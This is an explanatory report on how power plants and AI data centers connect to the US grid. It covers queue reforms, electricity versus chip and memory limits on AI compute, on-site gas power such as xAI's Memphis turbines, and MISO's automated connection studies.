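# AI Speeding the Grid Connections That Power More AI Compute

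## How power plants and data centers get connected to the grid

Training and running AI models takes large amounts of computing capacity, or compute, which needs electricity. The largest AI data centers draw as much power as a city. In many parts of the United States, developers wait years for a connection of that size. Engineers must first study its effect on the rest of the grid, officials must grant permits, and utilities must often build lines and substations. Grid operators, which run regional high-voltage networks, and some utilities and government agencies have begun to use AI and simpler automation to shorten this work.

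If AI speeds up the supply of power to AI, progress could feed on itself. The suspected loop has four steps:

1. Better AI shortens the work of connecting projects to the grid.
2. Connections come sooner, so more power reaches data centers.
3. With more power, more compute runs.
4. More compute helps developers build better AI, which goes back to work on step 1.

How much the first two steps can achieve depends on what takes up the years of waiting and on whether AI is speeding up connections for power plants or data centers, which join the grid through separate processes.

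### From gigawatts to chips

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, or a million kilowatts. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) gives two figures for scale. ERCOT, which runs the grid that supplies about 90 percent of Texas's electricity, had a record demand of 85.9 gigawatts in August 2024. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, part of a project led by OpenAI and SoftBank, will draw 1.2 gigawatts at its peak.

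That campus's 1.2 million kilowatts could power roughly 530,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation in wide use in 2026. A rack of 72 AI chips draws roughly 130 kilowatts, including the ordinary processors and networking around them, or about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. Assuming cooling and electrical losses add 25 percent, each chip needs about 2.26 kilowatts from the grid. If they added 10 percent, the campus could power about 600,000 chips, and if they added 40 percent, about 475,000. Newer chips tend to draw more power each, so the same campus would hold fewer of them, though each would do more work. Delaying such a connection by a year holds up roughly half a million chips, unless their owner finds another site for them.

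### A power plant's path to the grid

A power plant developer applies to the grid operator, or to the local utility in regions without one. The project then joins the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for studies and agreements. The application includes technical data about the plant, a deposit and proof of rights to the land. Staff check each application and send it back if something is missing. This can take months when hundreds of applications arrive together. PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves an area from New Jersey to Chicago. It closed its latest application window in late April 2026. PJM (2026) counted 811 generator requests totaling about 220 gigawatts. As of its June update, it had finished one round of checks and was partway through the second.

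The next step is the system impact study. The grid operator's engineers add the proposed plant to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and calculate how power would flow over the lines. If a line or transformer would overload, they identify the network upgrades (new or stronger equipment) that would prevent it and estimate their cost. The developer uses that estimate to decide whether to continue. Almost 40 percent of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point, according to Works in Progress. For the remaining projects, a facilities study determines how to physically connect the plant and provides a firmer cost estimate. The developer then signs an interconnection agreement, a contract that sets the terms and each side's share of the costs.

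These stages should be fairly quick under the current federal rule, Order No. 2023. According to Advanced Energy United's *Unpacking FERC Order No. 2023's Implications for Interconnection Reform*, the rule allows 60 days for talks with applicants, 150 days for the study, another 150 if the engineers must redo it, and 60 days to negotiate the agreement. That adds up to 14 months, not counting the facilities study. In practice, the process has taken much longer. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual report on the US queues, found a median of about 30 months from request to agreement for plants of 20 megawatts or more, among agreements signed since 2005. The laboratory's next update, as summarized by the American Public Power Association, put the median for 2025 at well over three years.

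The agreement ends the study process, but the plant is still far from running. The developer needs permits from local, state and sometimes federal authorities, a buyer for the power, financing and equipment. The company that owns the transmission lines also has to build the network upgrades. Because these jobs overlap, the data only show the total time from agreement to operation. Rand and colleagues report a median of 35 months for plants finished in 2024, up from 19 months in 2015. Their sample is limited to 1,161 plants, and delays in California affect the result, but the direction is consistent with other evidence. *Unlocking the Grid*, an analysis by the environmental group NRDC, found that most new plants faced more than three years of transmission construction after clearing the queue.

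Delays in this phase also have several causes. PJM (2026) categorized the reasons for requests between 2023 and the start of 2026 to move the construction milestones of projects with agreements. Permitting accounted for 29 percent and supply chains for 23 percent. PJM attributed another 11 percent to delays by transmission line owners and 9 percent to problems with testing and with drawing the first power from the grid. Testing and drawing first power are part of energization, when the utility switches on the connection and the plant runs its trials, which usually takes weeks or months.

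The median power plant completed in 2025 took 5.1 years to go from its first connection request to commercial operation, up from 3.2 years in 2015. *Interconnection Barriers Continue and Fundamental Reforms are Needed* (2026), a brief from the renewable energy trade group ACORE, reports these figures from Berkeley Lab. Gas plants took 3.4 years, batteries 3.6, solar farms 5.9 and wind farms 7.1. About half the wait, perhaps more, comes after the interconnection agreement. That share is approximate because the medians for the separate stages come from different sets of plants and do not add up exactly to the total. Shortening the wait after the agreement would require faster permits, equipment deliveries and construction, so even software that cut study time to zero would not affect it.

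In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT connects a plant without first requiring upgrades across the wider network, and orders it to cut its output when lines are full. The rest of the country mostly sells firm service, which assumes that the plant can deliver even when the grid is congested. Rand and colleagues found that requests filed since 2010 took an average of about 23 months to reach an agreement in ERCOT and about 35 months elsewhere. The difference in rules, which doesn't involve AI, is associated with a wait about a third shorter.

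### A data center's path to the grid

Utilities call a very big customer a large load, but the threshold varies. In Texas, special requirements start at 20 megawatts, with more at 75. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, starts at 10 or 50 megawatts, depending on the connection's voltage. These examples come from *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection*, a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory review by Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), who also stress that there is no standard way of managing load queues. Procedures may differ greatly even between neighboring utilities.

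To connect a data center, the developer applies to the local utility and states how many megawatts it wants, where, and by when. The utility checks the request, and its engineers, often with the transmission owner or grid operator, study whether the local network can carry the new demand. Studies for power plants examine whether the power can reach customers, while those for data centers, according to Powell and colleagues, put more weight on reliability at the site, how fast demand can swing, and backup equipment. The developer and utility then sign a service agreement that covers rates, deposits, and payment for upgrades. The developer obtains zoning and building permits, and the utility builds the substation and lines and then turns on the power, sometimes in stages as the campus grows.

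The length of each stage is hard to pin down, but as a rule of thumb the study takes months and major construction takes years. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a Berkeley Lab review of 41 possible ways to connect large loads faster, lists the length of the process among the questions the industry still has to answer. A veteran developer quoted by Powell and colleagues said that a few years earlier the company could get electricity almost anywhere in the country within a year, but that upgrades and connection could now take five to seven years or more. This one developer's experience probably describes crowded areas better than the country as a whole. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh said in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that companies still typically ask for power within two years, and predicted that 50 to 60 percent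 of data center projects would come late.

### Two queues, and which one AI is speeding up

The queues are separate partly for legal reasons. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sets the rules for connecting power plants to the transmission grid in most of the country, while states regulate retail service to customers such as data centers. In *Governing the Energy Bottleneck*, Wiseman and McHale attribute much of the trouble with connections to the split in authority among federal, state and private bodies, along with a physical shortage of transmission. FERC took up large loads in a set of orders in June 2026, but it has regulated generator connections in detail for more than 20 years.

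Both lists can be very large. In June 2026, the plant queue in Texas held 1,949 requests for about 463 gigawatts, according to ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview* (2026). Data centers in the state's separate load queue had requested 143.5 gigawatts by October 2025, according to Works in Progress, though many of them may never be built.

Most of the AI and automation so far has been used in the queue for power plants. *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* (Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the seven regional grid operators and found software being used for applications, for building the grid models that studies start from, and for legal documents and cost calculations. These uses directly help the developer of a solar farm or gas plant, but they help a data center only if the new plant removes the specific shortage delaying it.

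Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities generally do not connect customers they cannot serve reliably. Where generation is short, a data center may therefore have to wait for someone else's power plant to connect, or accept service that the utility can interrupt. In a passage quoted by ACORE, Berkeley Lab researchers think the generator queue may be the main bottleneck for large loads in some places. Elsewhere, the data center needs a new substation or transmission line, which faster studies of power plants would not speed up.

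The queues for power plants and large loads also overlap in a few ways. SPP has developed procedures for large loads that arrive with their own generation, and MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest, has proposed a quick agreement for plants that serve a load at the same connection point and send no power into the wider grid. Campbell and colleagues warn that the surge in large-load requests in Texas may slow the plant queue, because both need some of the same models and engineers. Automation that frees engineers from plant studies could therefore speed up load studies, though this depends on how a grid operator uses the time it saves.

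### Why the queues grew

The median wait for power plants rose from 20 months in 2005 to 60 months in 2025, according to *Transmission grid connection processes improving, but still too slow and unpredictable* (2026), a statement from Advanced Energy United, a clean energy business association. The process dates from 2003, and Seel notes in *Queued Up* (2025) that it was designed for fewer, larger power plants. Wind, solar and battery developers then began to file more requests than anyone had planned for, while spare room on the transmission lines ran out.

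Applying also cost almost nothing, and it was the only good way for a developer to learn the price of a connection. A company unsure where to build could file requests for several sites, wait for the studies and keep the cheapest. This made sense for each company but was bad for the line as a whole. Rand and colleagues found that 72 percent of all requests filed from 2000 to 2019 had been withdrawn by the end of 2024, and only 19 percent had become working plants.

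When a project withdraws, the time spent studying it is wasted, and engineers may also have to redo later studies that assumed it would be built. Suppose plant A needs a new transformer. The engineers add the transformer to their model before studying plant B, which is next in line. If A withdraws, nobody pays for the transformer, so the engineers have to redo B's study, and B may have to pay for the transformer instead. If the added cost makes B withdraw too, plant C faces the same problem. Works in Progress describes an extreme case in which a restudy raised the upgrade costs of a 242-megawatt wind project from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project was already operating.

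Withdrawals are associated with high upgrade costs. ACORE cites a study of projects seeking firm service in which those that withdrew had faced median upgrade costs of $235 per kilowatt, compared with $34 for those that succeeded. For a 200-megawatt plant, that would be $47 million compared with about $7 million. A late withdrawal disrupts more of the studies for projects behind it in the queue. Among the 2024 withdrawals whose stage was recorded, more than a third came during or after the facilities study.

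Faster software can redo a study in less time, but developers will still drop out when the price is too high. Campbell and colleagues conclude that automation alone does not address the withdrawals and lack of spare grid capacity that lead to restudies. They also conclude that grid operators who combine automation with stricter entry rules or advance construction seem more likely to keep to their schedules.

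### What the 2023 reform changed

FERC issued Order No. 2023 in July 2023. In its explainer on the rule, FERC reported that 68 percent of the 2,179 studies completed in 2022 were late. Until the order, engineers by default studied requests one at a time, in order of arrival, an approach called "first-come, first-served". The order requires them to study projects in groups, called clusters, on a "first-ready, first-served" basis. Projects in a cluster share the cost of an upgrade in proportion to how much each contributes to the need for it. When one project withdraws, the results change less than they did when projects were studied one at a time, but costs can still rise for all the projects that remain.

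Joining the queue now costs developers more. A developer must show rights to 90 percent of the site when it applies and to all of it by the facilities study, and must put down deposits that grow as the project advances. A developer whose withdrawal harms others in the queue pays a penalty. Grid operators and utilities now face penalties for late studies; previously, they only had to make "reasonable efforts". They must also publish maps of spare capacity so that developers can learn about a location without filing a request.

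Every regional grid operator under FERC's authority except New England's had already moved to clusters before the 2023 order took effect, and the order does not apply to ERCOT. The queues have since shrunk, from nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 2,061 two years later by Berkeley Lab's count. For the seven regional operators alone, Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, reports a drop of 460 gigawatts between 2023 and 2026 and attributes it mainly to queue reforms in California, PJM and New York. ACORE adds other likely causes, including the phaseout of tax credits for wind and solar, so the decline is not due to the order alone.

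Weak projects also leave the queue sooner. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 21 months, down from 40 months in 2024, according to *Queues Are Healing* (2026) by Interconnection.fyi, a firm that collects queue data. PJM removed 353 leftover requests from 2022 and 2023 during those six months, which if anything would have raised the median. The shorter wait before withdrawal is probably the best sign that the new entry rules are working as intended.

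It is less clear whether plants connect any faster. Interconnection.fyi found that plants finished in the first half of 2026 took a median of 4.8 years from request to operation, down from 5.5 years in 2025. Its figures run higher than Berkeley Lab's. But the typical plant in that group applied around 2021, before the order existed. In June 2026, Campbell and colleagues saw no strong evidence yet of faster connections. PJM's spring 2026 applicants will be a better test because they are the first to go through its reformed process from the start. PJM designed that process to finish studies within one to two years, so results should come in 2027 or 2028.

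## How far electricity limits AI compute, and data centers that bypass the grid

Faster grid connections add AI compute only when electricity is the last thing a data center is waiting for. A data center also needs chips, memory, a building and money, and it cannot start until it has them all. If its chips will not arrive until 2029, connecting it to the grid in 2028 instead of 2029 does not let it start sooner. Some developers avoid part of the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, known as behind-the-meter generation, though this usually costs more.

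### The evidence that electricity is the limit

The Washington think tank CSIS argued in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) that electricity was the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. Data centers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market for them, faced waits of up to seven years for power. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that the company had chips in storage that it could not plug in. He said Microsoft was short of finished buildings with power, so slow construction was probably part of the delay.

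*What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) quotes the heads of Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI describing energy as a limit on AI. Their companies would benefit from policies that speed up power supply, so their opinions are weaker evidence than idle chips. Kathryn Burke of Marsh was more cautious, telling Osmonbekov that access to power was "probably the number one, if not top five" bottleneck for US data centers.

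Gillett thinks the United States has enough energy and that the problem is connecting new data centers and power plants to the grid, but CSIS thinks the country also has almost no spare generation. American power plants could produce 1,318 gigawatts at full output, 172 more than in 2010, but much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which may not be running when demand peaks. PJM therefore counts only part of each plant's capacity toward its needs: 95 percent for nuclear, 84 for coal, 78 for gas, 34 for onshore wind and 13 for solar. At those rates, it takes about 6,500 megawatts of solar to replace a 1,000-megawatt coal plant.

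CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country and found that usable capacity had not grown since 2010 and may have fallen. This method is rough because other regions use different percentages. The two views are compatible, because a grid can have spare energy in most hours of the year but too little at the peak. But if CSIS is right about the peak, studying a data center's connection faster will help little until someone builds a power plant.

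In its November 2026 annual outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centers would use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). They used 485 in 2025. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, about the peak demand of the United Kingdom. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centers would together need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak, according to the Chinese news report *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (Eastmoney, 2026).

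Morales calls power grids, rather than chips, the real bottleneck. But the outlook itself lists shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment alongside delayed grid connections, according to Asianet Newsable's report, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

Electricity limits AI compute much more in some regions than in others. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimated data center demand in 2030 as a share of each region's generating capacity. The share was close to 50 percent in Ireland, above 25 percent in Oregon and between 20 and 30 percent in Virginia, but below 10 percent in Texas and Japan. They assumed that electricity use by six leading technology companies would grow 13 to 17 percent a year. AI-focused data centers grew by 50 percent in 2025, so the actual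 strain could be considerably higher.

Developers can respond by building elsewhere. CSIS notes that data centers for training models do not have to be near customers, and that Louisiana and Mississippi, which had almost no data centers, have attracted projects of several gigawatts. The seven-year wait in Northern Virginia is therefore a poor guide to waits at training sites.

### Chips, memory and money

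*Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an IEA report (Spencer and Singh, 2026), compares the shortages that slow down data centers. The longest waits are for grid connections and gas turbines, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory already limits how many AI servers manufacturers can make.

| Input | Wait or shortage reported by Spencer and Singh |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | 5 to 10 years in many jurisdictions |
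| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Transformer | 2 to 3 years on average |
| High-bandwidth memory | Shortage until at least late 2027; a new factory takes about 2 years |

High-bandwidth memory supplies AI chips with data fast enough to keep them busy. The leading chip systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. Making a gigabyte of it takes three times as much factory capacity as making a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while inventories fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. The war in the Middle East has since damaged helium production in Qatar, which had supplied about a third of the world's helium. Chip factories need helium for cooling.

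Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027, which is close to the data center growth the IEA already expects. If the analysts' estimate is right, faster grid connections cannot add much to the world's AI compute before 2028 and would mostly affect where the servers go.

Money may be just as tight. An advanced AI data center costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its chips, or five to ten times as much as a nuclear plant of the same power. At those prices, the $715 billion that the leading hyperscalers and newer cloud companies plan to invest in 2026 would pay for 14 to 18 gigawatts, less than the memory supply would allow. The comparison is rough, since other companies also build data centers and not all the spending goes to AI. The planned investment will use up almost all the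 cash that the largest of these companies generate, so further growth depends on lenders and investors. Local opposition also blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

None of these shortages has stopped growth. The capacity of the largest AI sites more than tripled in 18 months, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Through 2027, memory and money will probably limit global AI compute at least as much as electricity does, though electricity is the tighter limit in crowded places such as Northern Virginia. After that, electricity is likely to matter more, because a memory factory takes about two years to build and a grid connection often takes five years or more.

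### The projection of 100 gigawatts by 2030

According to Gillett, Epoch AI (a research group that tracks trends in AI) and EPRI (a research institute for the electric power industry) jointly projected that AI's power needs would reach 100 gigawatts worldwide in 2030 if growth continued at its 2025 rate. This extrapolation assumes that demand for AI keeps rising and that no shortage becomes severe enough to slow construction.

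IEA slides titled *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) project that electricity use by AI-focused data centers will triple between 2025 and 2030, while use by conventional ones will grow 40 percent. Spencer and Singh expect total data center use to rise from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours over the same period. If both projections are right, AI-focused data centers used about 170 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use about 510 in 2030.

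Spread over a year, 510 terawatt-hours is an average of 58 gigawatts. Data centers rarely run at full capacity, so they need more capacity than that. EPRI found that hyperscale sites used about 75 percent of their connected capacity. At that rate, the IEA's projection implies roughly 77 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2030, up from about 26 in 2025. At the 57 percent EPRI found for smaller sites that several companies share, it would be about 100 gigawatts in 2030, the same as the joint projection.

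The projection of 100 gigawatts therefore looks plausible, if a little high. Going from 26 to 100 gigawatts in five years requires growth of about 31 percent a year, well below the 50 percent growth in electricity use that the IEA measured for AI-focused data centers in 2025. Epoch AI and EPRI may have counted AI capacity more narrowly and started from a smaller number. The supply of memory would not rule out the projection either, since 25 gigawatts of servers a year adds up to 125 gigawatts over five years, although some would replace old servers.

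### xAI in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the best-known developer that did not wait for the grid. In 2024 it began turning an empty appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data center called Colossus. xAI says it built the first phase, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days. Chips of that generation needed roughly 1.5 kilowatts each, including the equipment around them, or about 150 megawatts in total.

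xAI asked the local utility for 150 megawatts. A request of that size needed approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that supplies Memphis, and its board agreed in November 2024. By then the first chips had been running for months. The new substation that could deliver the full amount did not start up until May 2025.

To fill the gap, xAI rented gas-fired generators that trucks can haul. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 gas turbines at the site with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. By then xAI had roughly doubled the number of chips, so the turbines were powering an expansion as well as covering the original request.

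CSIS says the rented generators cost far more per unit of electricity than the large gas plants that supply the grid. Spencer and Singh give general figures of $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour for on-site gas power with less reliable turbines, compared with as little as $60 for large industrial customers in the cheapest states. At those prices, a 150-megawatt data center running at 70 percent of capacity would pay about $110 million to $150 million more a year. That is about 2 percent of the $6 billion to $7.5 billion that the data center itself would cost at 2026 prices.

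The turbines also led to a dispute over air pollution. xAI first ran them without an air permit. The company and county officials relied on an exemption for equipment that stays in one place for less than a year. The law center, representing the civil rights organization NAACP, argued that the Clean Air Act required a permit for turbines of this size, and gave notice in June 2025 that it intended to sue. In July the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines totaling 247 megawatts. xAI later installed more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where residents and environmental groups also objected.

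The turbines let xAI run most of its first chips about ten months before the substation was ready. Much of that speed came from renting existing equipment in a place where regulators initially did not require a permit. A developer who has to order new turbines and get a permit first would likely wait much longer.

### How much on-site power developers plan

Kauf puts the US pipeline of on-site gas projects for data centers at 47 gigawatts as of June 2026. The IEA found from satellite images that only about one-fifth of the projects had begun clearing land or building. If those projects are of average size, they total 9 to 10 gigawatts.

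Spencer and Singh expect 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. Because these plants need spare generators, they would meet only 9 to 20 gigawatts of data center demand. On-site projects would cover 6 to 13 percent of the growth in US data center capacity. Many developers plan to connect to the grid eventually and keep their generators as backup.

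### What limits on-site power

**Reliability.** Data centers usually aim to have power at least 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A gas turbine is typically available 85 to 95 percent of the time. Suppose a 1-gigawatt data center runs on 100-megawatt turbines that each work 95 percent of the time. If it had ten, they would all be working only about 60 percent of the time. The site would be short of power for about 27 hours a year with 13 turbines, about 28 minutes with 15, and about 3 minutes with 16. Spencer and Singh similarly find that a 1-gigawatt site needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines, or more.

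This calculation assumes that turbines fail independently. If they all depend on one gas pipeline, a single interruption can stop them all, so the site may also need stored liquid fuel or diesel generators. AI computing's power demand can also change very quickly. Spencer and Singh cite a data center block used for AI training whose demand jumped from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. Even fast-starting turbines derived from aircraft engines need about five minutes to reach full output, so on-site plants need batteries to cover the difference.

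At Spencer and Singh's prices, 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines cost roughly $2 billion to $4 billion, or 4 to 11 percent of the cost of a 1-gigawatt AI data center. That small share helps explain why developers consider on-site power. In Europe, where gas is more expensive, on-site power would cost $190 to $300 per megawatt-hour, while industrial customers on the grid pay an average of $150. Almost all the projects are therefore in the United States.

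Worldwide turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025. The leading manufacturers can build 50 to 60 gigawatts a year, and US customers alone ordered about 54. Only about a tenth of those US orders were to power data centers directly, so data center developers compete with utilities for the same production. On-site plants need transformers as well as turbines. Spencer and Singh conclude that building on-site power may be no faster than waiting for the grid, because turbines take so long to arrive.

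Turbine shortages also affect plants that grid operators have tried to speed up. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review* that a developer asked for a waiver to change its project in PJM's fast-track process because of turbine backlogs. The backlogs delayed the plant even though its grid study was shorter. PJM objected that a waiver would be unfair to other developers.

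A data center that runs on its own gas plant needs a pipeline with spare capacity, which is scarce in some regions. In 2025 CSIS considered American gas plentiful and cheap, but the war in the Middle East has since raised generation costs in many regions, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Large turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, so a big on-site plant generally needs an air permit before construction starts. Some developers use fuel cells in areas with strict limits on pollution or noise.

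### China

China offers a partial test of what happens when electricity is easier to get. It added about 357 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2024, while the United States installed about 35, by CSIS's figures. China's central government also plans power lines and data centers together. Its "East Data, West Compute" program steers computing toward western provinces, which have more land and energy.

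The United States nevertheless has more AI compute than China. The most likely reason is that American export controls have restricted China's access to the most advanced chips since 2022. Money and demand matter too. Spencer and Singh report that Chinese officials, including the president, have warned against overinvestment in data centers, and that developers have canceled many projects. China registered 42 clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips each in 2025, so construction is continuing, but plentiful electricity has not been enough for it to catch up.

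This comparison suggests that a country can relieve its electricity shortage and then be limited by chips. The same could happen in the United States if connections became much faster while memory remained scarce. The comparison is indirect, though. Large additions of wind and solar do not show how long a particular Chinese data center waits for its connection, and new plants in western China may be far from the cities where customers are.

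### What a shorter queue is worth to a developer

A developer that can generate power on site will start computing with whichever power source is ready first. Suppose a grid connection takes five years and an on-site plant takes two. If automation cuts the grid wait to four years, the chips still start running after two. The developer saves money because it relies on expensive on-site power for two years instead of three, but computing would start earlier only if the grid wait fell below two years.

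At the prices used in the Memphis estimate, a 1-gigawatt data center running at 70 percent of capacity could save about $740 million to $980 million for each year cut from the wait for a grid connection. The saving would be smaller with more reliable turbines. It would also be smaller if the developer had already bought the turbines, because connecting to the grid would then save only fuel and running costs.

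A developer that can't generate power on site loses much more from a year of waiting. If half of the $40 billion to $50 billion cost of a 1-gigawatt site goes to chips that lose their value over five years, storing them for a year wastes $4 billion to $5 billion. Ordering the chips later can reduce this loss, but the developer still gives up a year of revenue.

Most new capacity will still depend on the grid, so a shorter queue can bring compute online sooner where the chips are ready and the connection study is causing the delay. More than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, storage and large loads are stalled in queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency estimates that more flexible connection rules and equipment that lets existing lines carry more power could also make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects in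 the near term.

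## Automated engineering studies at the Midwest grid operator MISO

MISO runs the high-voltage grid in 15 central US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba, an area with 45 million people. In 2025 it began using software for the first round of its studies of new power plants, which its engineers had mostly done by hand. In a test, the software took 10 days to reproduce a study that had taken nearly two years. MISO's queue has still kept falling behind schedule, mainly because older groups of projects hold up newer ones and engineers still do the later studies by conventional methods.

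### What a connection study calculates

MISO studies projects in clusters, which it calls cycles. Each cycle goes through three study phases, then talks on the interconnection agreement. After each of the first two phases, developers must commit more money or leave. *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation* (Westphal, 2025) gives planned lengths of about 100 days for Phase 1, 105 for Phase 2, 60 for Phase 3 and 108 for the agreement, or 373 days in all. Westphal, a senior manager at MISO, says cycles have actually been taking three to four years.

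MISO described its method in June 2026 at one of the meetings in DOE's *i2X Studies, Tools, and Interconnection Consistency and Harmonization* (2026), a series run by the US Department of Energy. The main calculation has eight steps:

1. **Build the grid model.** Engineers start from MISO's planning model of the grid five years ahead, including the transmission lines it has already approved. One version represents the summer peak and another a summer period with lower demand.
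2. **Update the queue.** They add the projects that applied earlier, along with the upgrades those projects need, and remove projects that have withdrawn.
3. **Dispatch the plants.** They switch on the new plants at a percentage of full output that depends on fuel and season, then turn down existing plants so that supply still equals demand.
4. **Solve the power flow.** Software calculates how much power each line carries and the voltage at each point on the grid.
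5. **Test outages.** The engineers remove one line or other piece of equipment, solve the power flow again, put it back and remove the next.
6. **List the overloads.** They compare the results with and without the new plants to find the problems that the new plants cause.
7. **Choose upgrades.** They add new or stronger equipment to the model and repeat the calculation until no overloads remain.
8. **Divide the cost** among the projects that contribute to each overload.

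These studies can be large. MISO (2025) reports that Phase 1 of the 2022 cycle covered 778 requests totaling 141.4 gigawatts. The engineers used five versions of the grid model, with separate ones for batteries charging and discharging. They tested the loss of each piece of equipment at 68 kilovolts or above, as well as many combined failures.

### A worked example with three lines

Suppose three substations, A, B and C, are joined by three identical lines, each with a limit of 180 megawatts. A 300-megawatt plant connects at A, and all the customers are at B. Power flows from A to B both directly and through C, and more of it takes the route with less reactance, a line's opposition to alternating current. The route through C is two lines long, so it has twice the reactance and carries half as much power. The plant therefore sends 200 megawatts over the direct line and 100 through C.

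Engineers can calculate this with a simplified method called DC power flow. Each substation has a voltage angle, which describes the timing of its alternating current, and the flow on a line equals the difference between the angles at its two ends divided by the line's reactance. Set each reactance to 1 and the angle at B to zero, and call the other two angles *a* and *c*:

- The direct line carries *a*.
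- The line from A to C carries *a* − *c*.
- The line from C to B carries *c*.

Nobody produces or uses power at C, so the flow in, *a* − *c*, must equal the flow out, *c*. That makes *c* half of *a*. The two flows leaving A, *a* and half of *a*, must add up to the plant's 300 megawatts, so *a* is 200 and the route through C carries 100.

The direct line is now 20 megawatts over its limit. Each megawatt the plant cuts takes only two-thirds of a megawatt off that line, so the plant must cut 30 megawatts and can run at 270. MISO uses the same formula, dividing the overload by the plant's effect on the line, to work out how much of a plant's output it can deliver.

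The outage test is stricter. If the direct line fails, all of the plant's output has to go through C, where each line can carry only 180 megawatts. Because a line can fail without warning, the plant must stay at or below 180 megawatts even when all three lines are working. In outage tests, MISO allows lines to reach an emergency rating, which is usually somewhat higher than the normal rating. If the emergency rating were 200 megawatts, the plant could produce up to 200.

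Adding a second line between A and B would only partly solve the problem. If one of the two direct lines failed, the grid would return to its original three lines, and the remaining direct line would again carry 200 of the plant's 300 megawatts. Because each line is limited to 180 megawatts, the plant could run at 270 megawatts at most. To reach 300, the engineers would have to add another upgrade and run all the tests again.

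The original three lines, with a 150-megawatt plant added at C, show how MISO divides costs. If the line from C to B fails, both plants must send all their power over the direct line, which would then carry 450 megawatts. MISO divides the cost of an upgrade in proportion to each project's largest effect on the overloaded line, which here is 300 megawatts for the plant at A and 150 megawatts for the plant at C. If the upgrade cost $30 million, the plant at A would pay $20 million and the plant at C $10 million.

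The DC method ignores voltage problems and the energy that lines lose as heat. The full calculation, AC power flow, includes both. Its equations are nonlinear, so the software starts with a guess and improves it step by step. On a model with tens of thousands of substations and lines, the software sometimes fails to find a solution. An engineer must then work out whether the data contain a mistake or the grid couldn't operate under the modeled conditions.

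### What the software automates

Pearl Street Technologies, a Pittsburgh company, developed the software MISO adopted, SUGAR (Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables). The engineering firm Ulteig had already tried it on MISO's planning models, as Pearl Street's *Power Flow Model Building with SUGAR* (2022) describes. By July 2025 the team behind SUGAR was working at Enverus, an energy data company.

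| Step | What SUGAR does | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Building the models | Combines the planning model with data on each project and checks for common errors | Data automation |
| Power flow and outages | Finds likely overloads with a DC calculation and verifies them with an AC one | Numerical solving |
| Choosing upgrades | Follows selection rules that MISO published in a white paper | Written rules |
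| Dividing costs | Applies MISO's cost-sharing formula | Arithmetic |
| Reporting | Produces the appendices to the study report | Document automation |

As MISO and Pearl Street describe it, this automation does not use machine learning. SUGAR's solver uses ideas from computer chip simulation to solve equations, rather than learning from examples. The speed-up at MISO therefore did not come from better AI, and giving AI developers more compute would not make SUGAR faster. AI could still help programmers write such software sooner.

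Much of the time saved probably comes from faster data handling. Campbell and colleagues found that MISO's engineers had spent most of their time assembling data for the models and identifying upgrades. Andrew Martin, co-founder of Nira Energy, which also sells grid-planning software, told pv magazine USA that many transmission engineers spend 80 to 90 percent of their time on tasks such as moving text files between programs. Martin has a product to sell, but his estimate is consistent with Campbell and colleagues' account.

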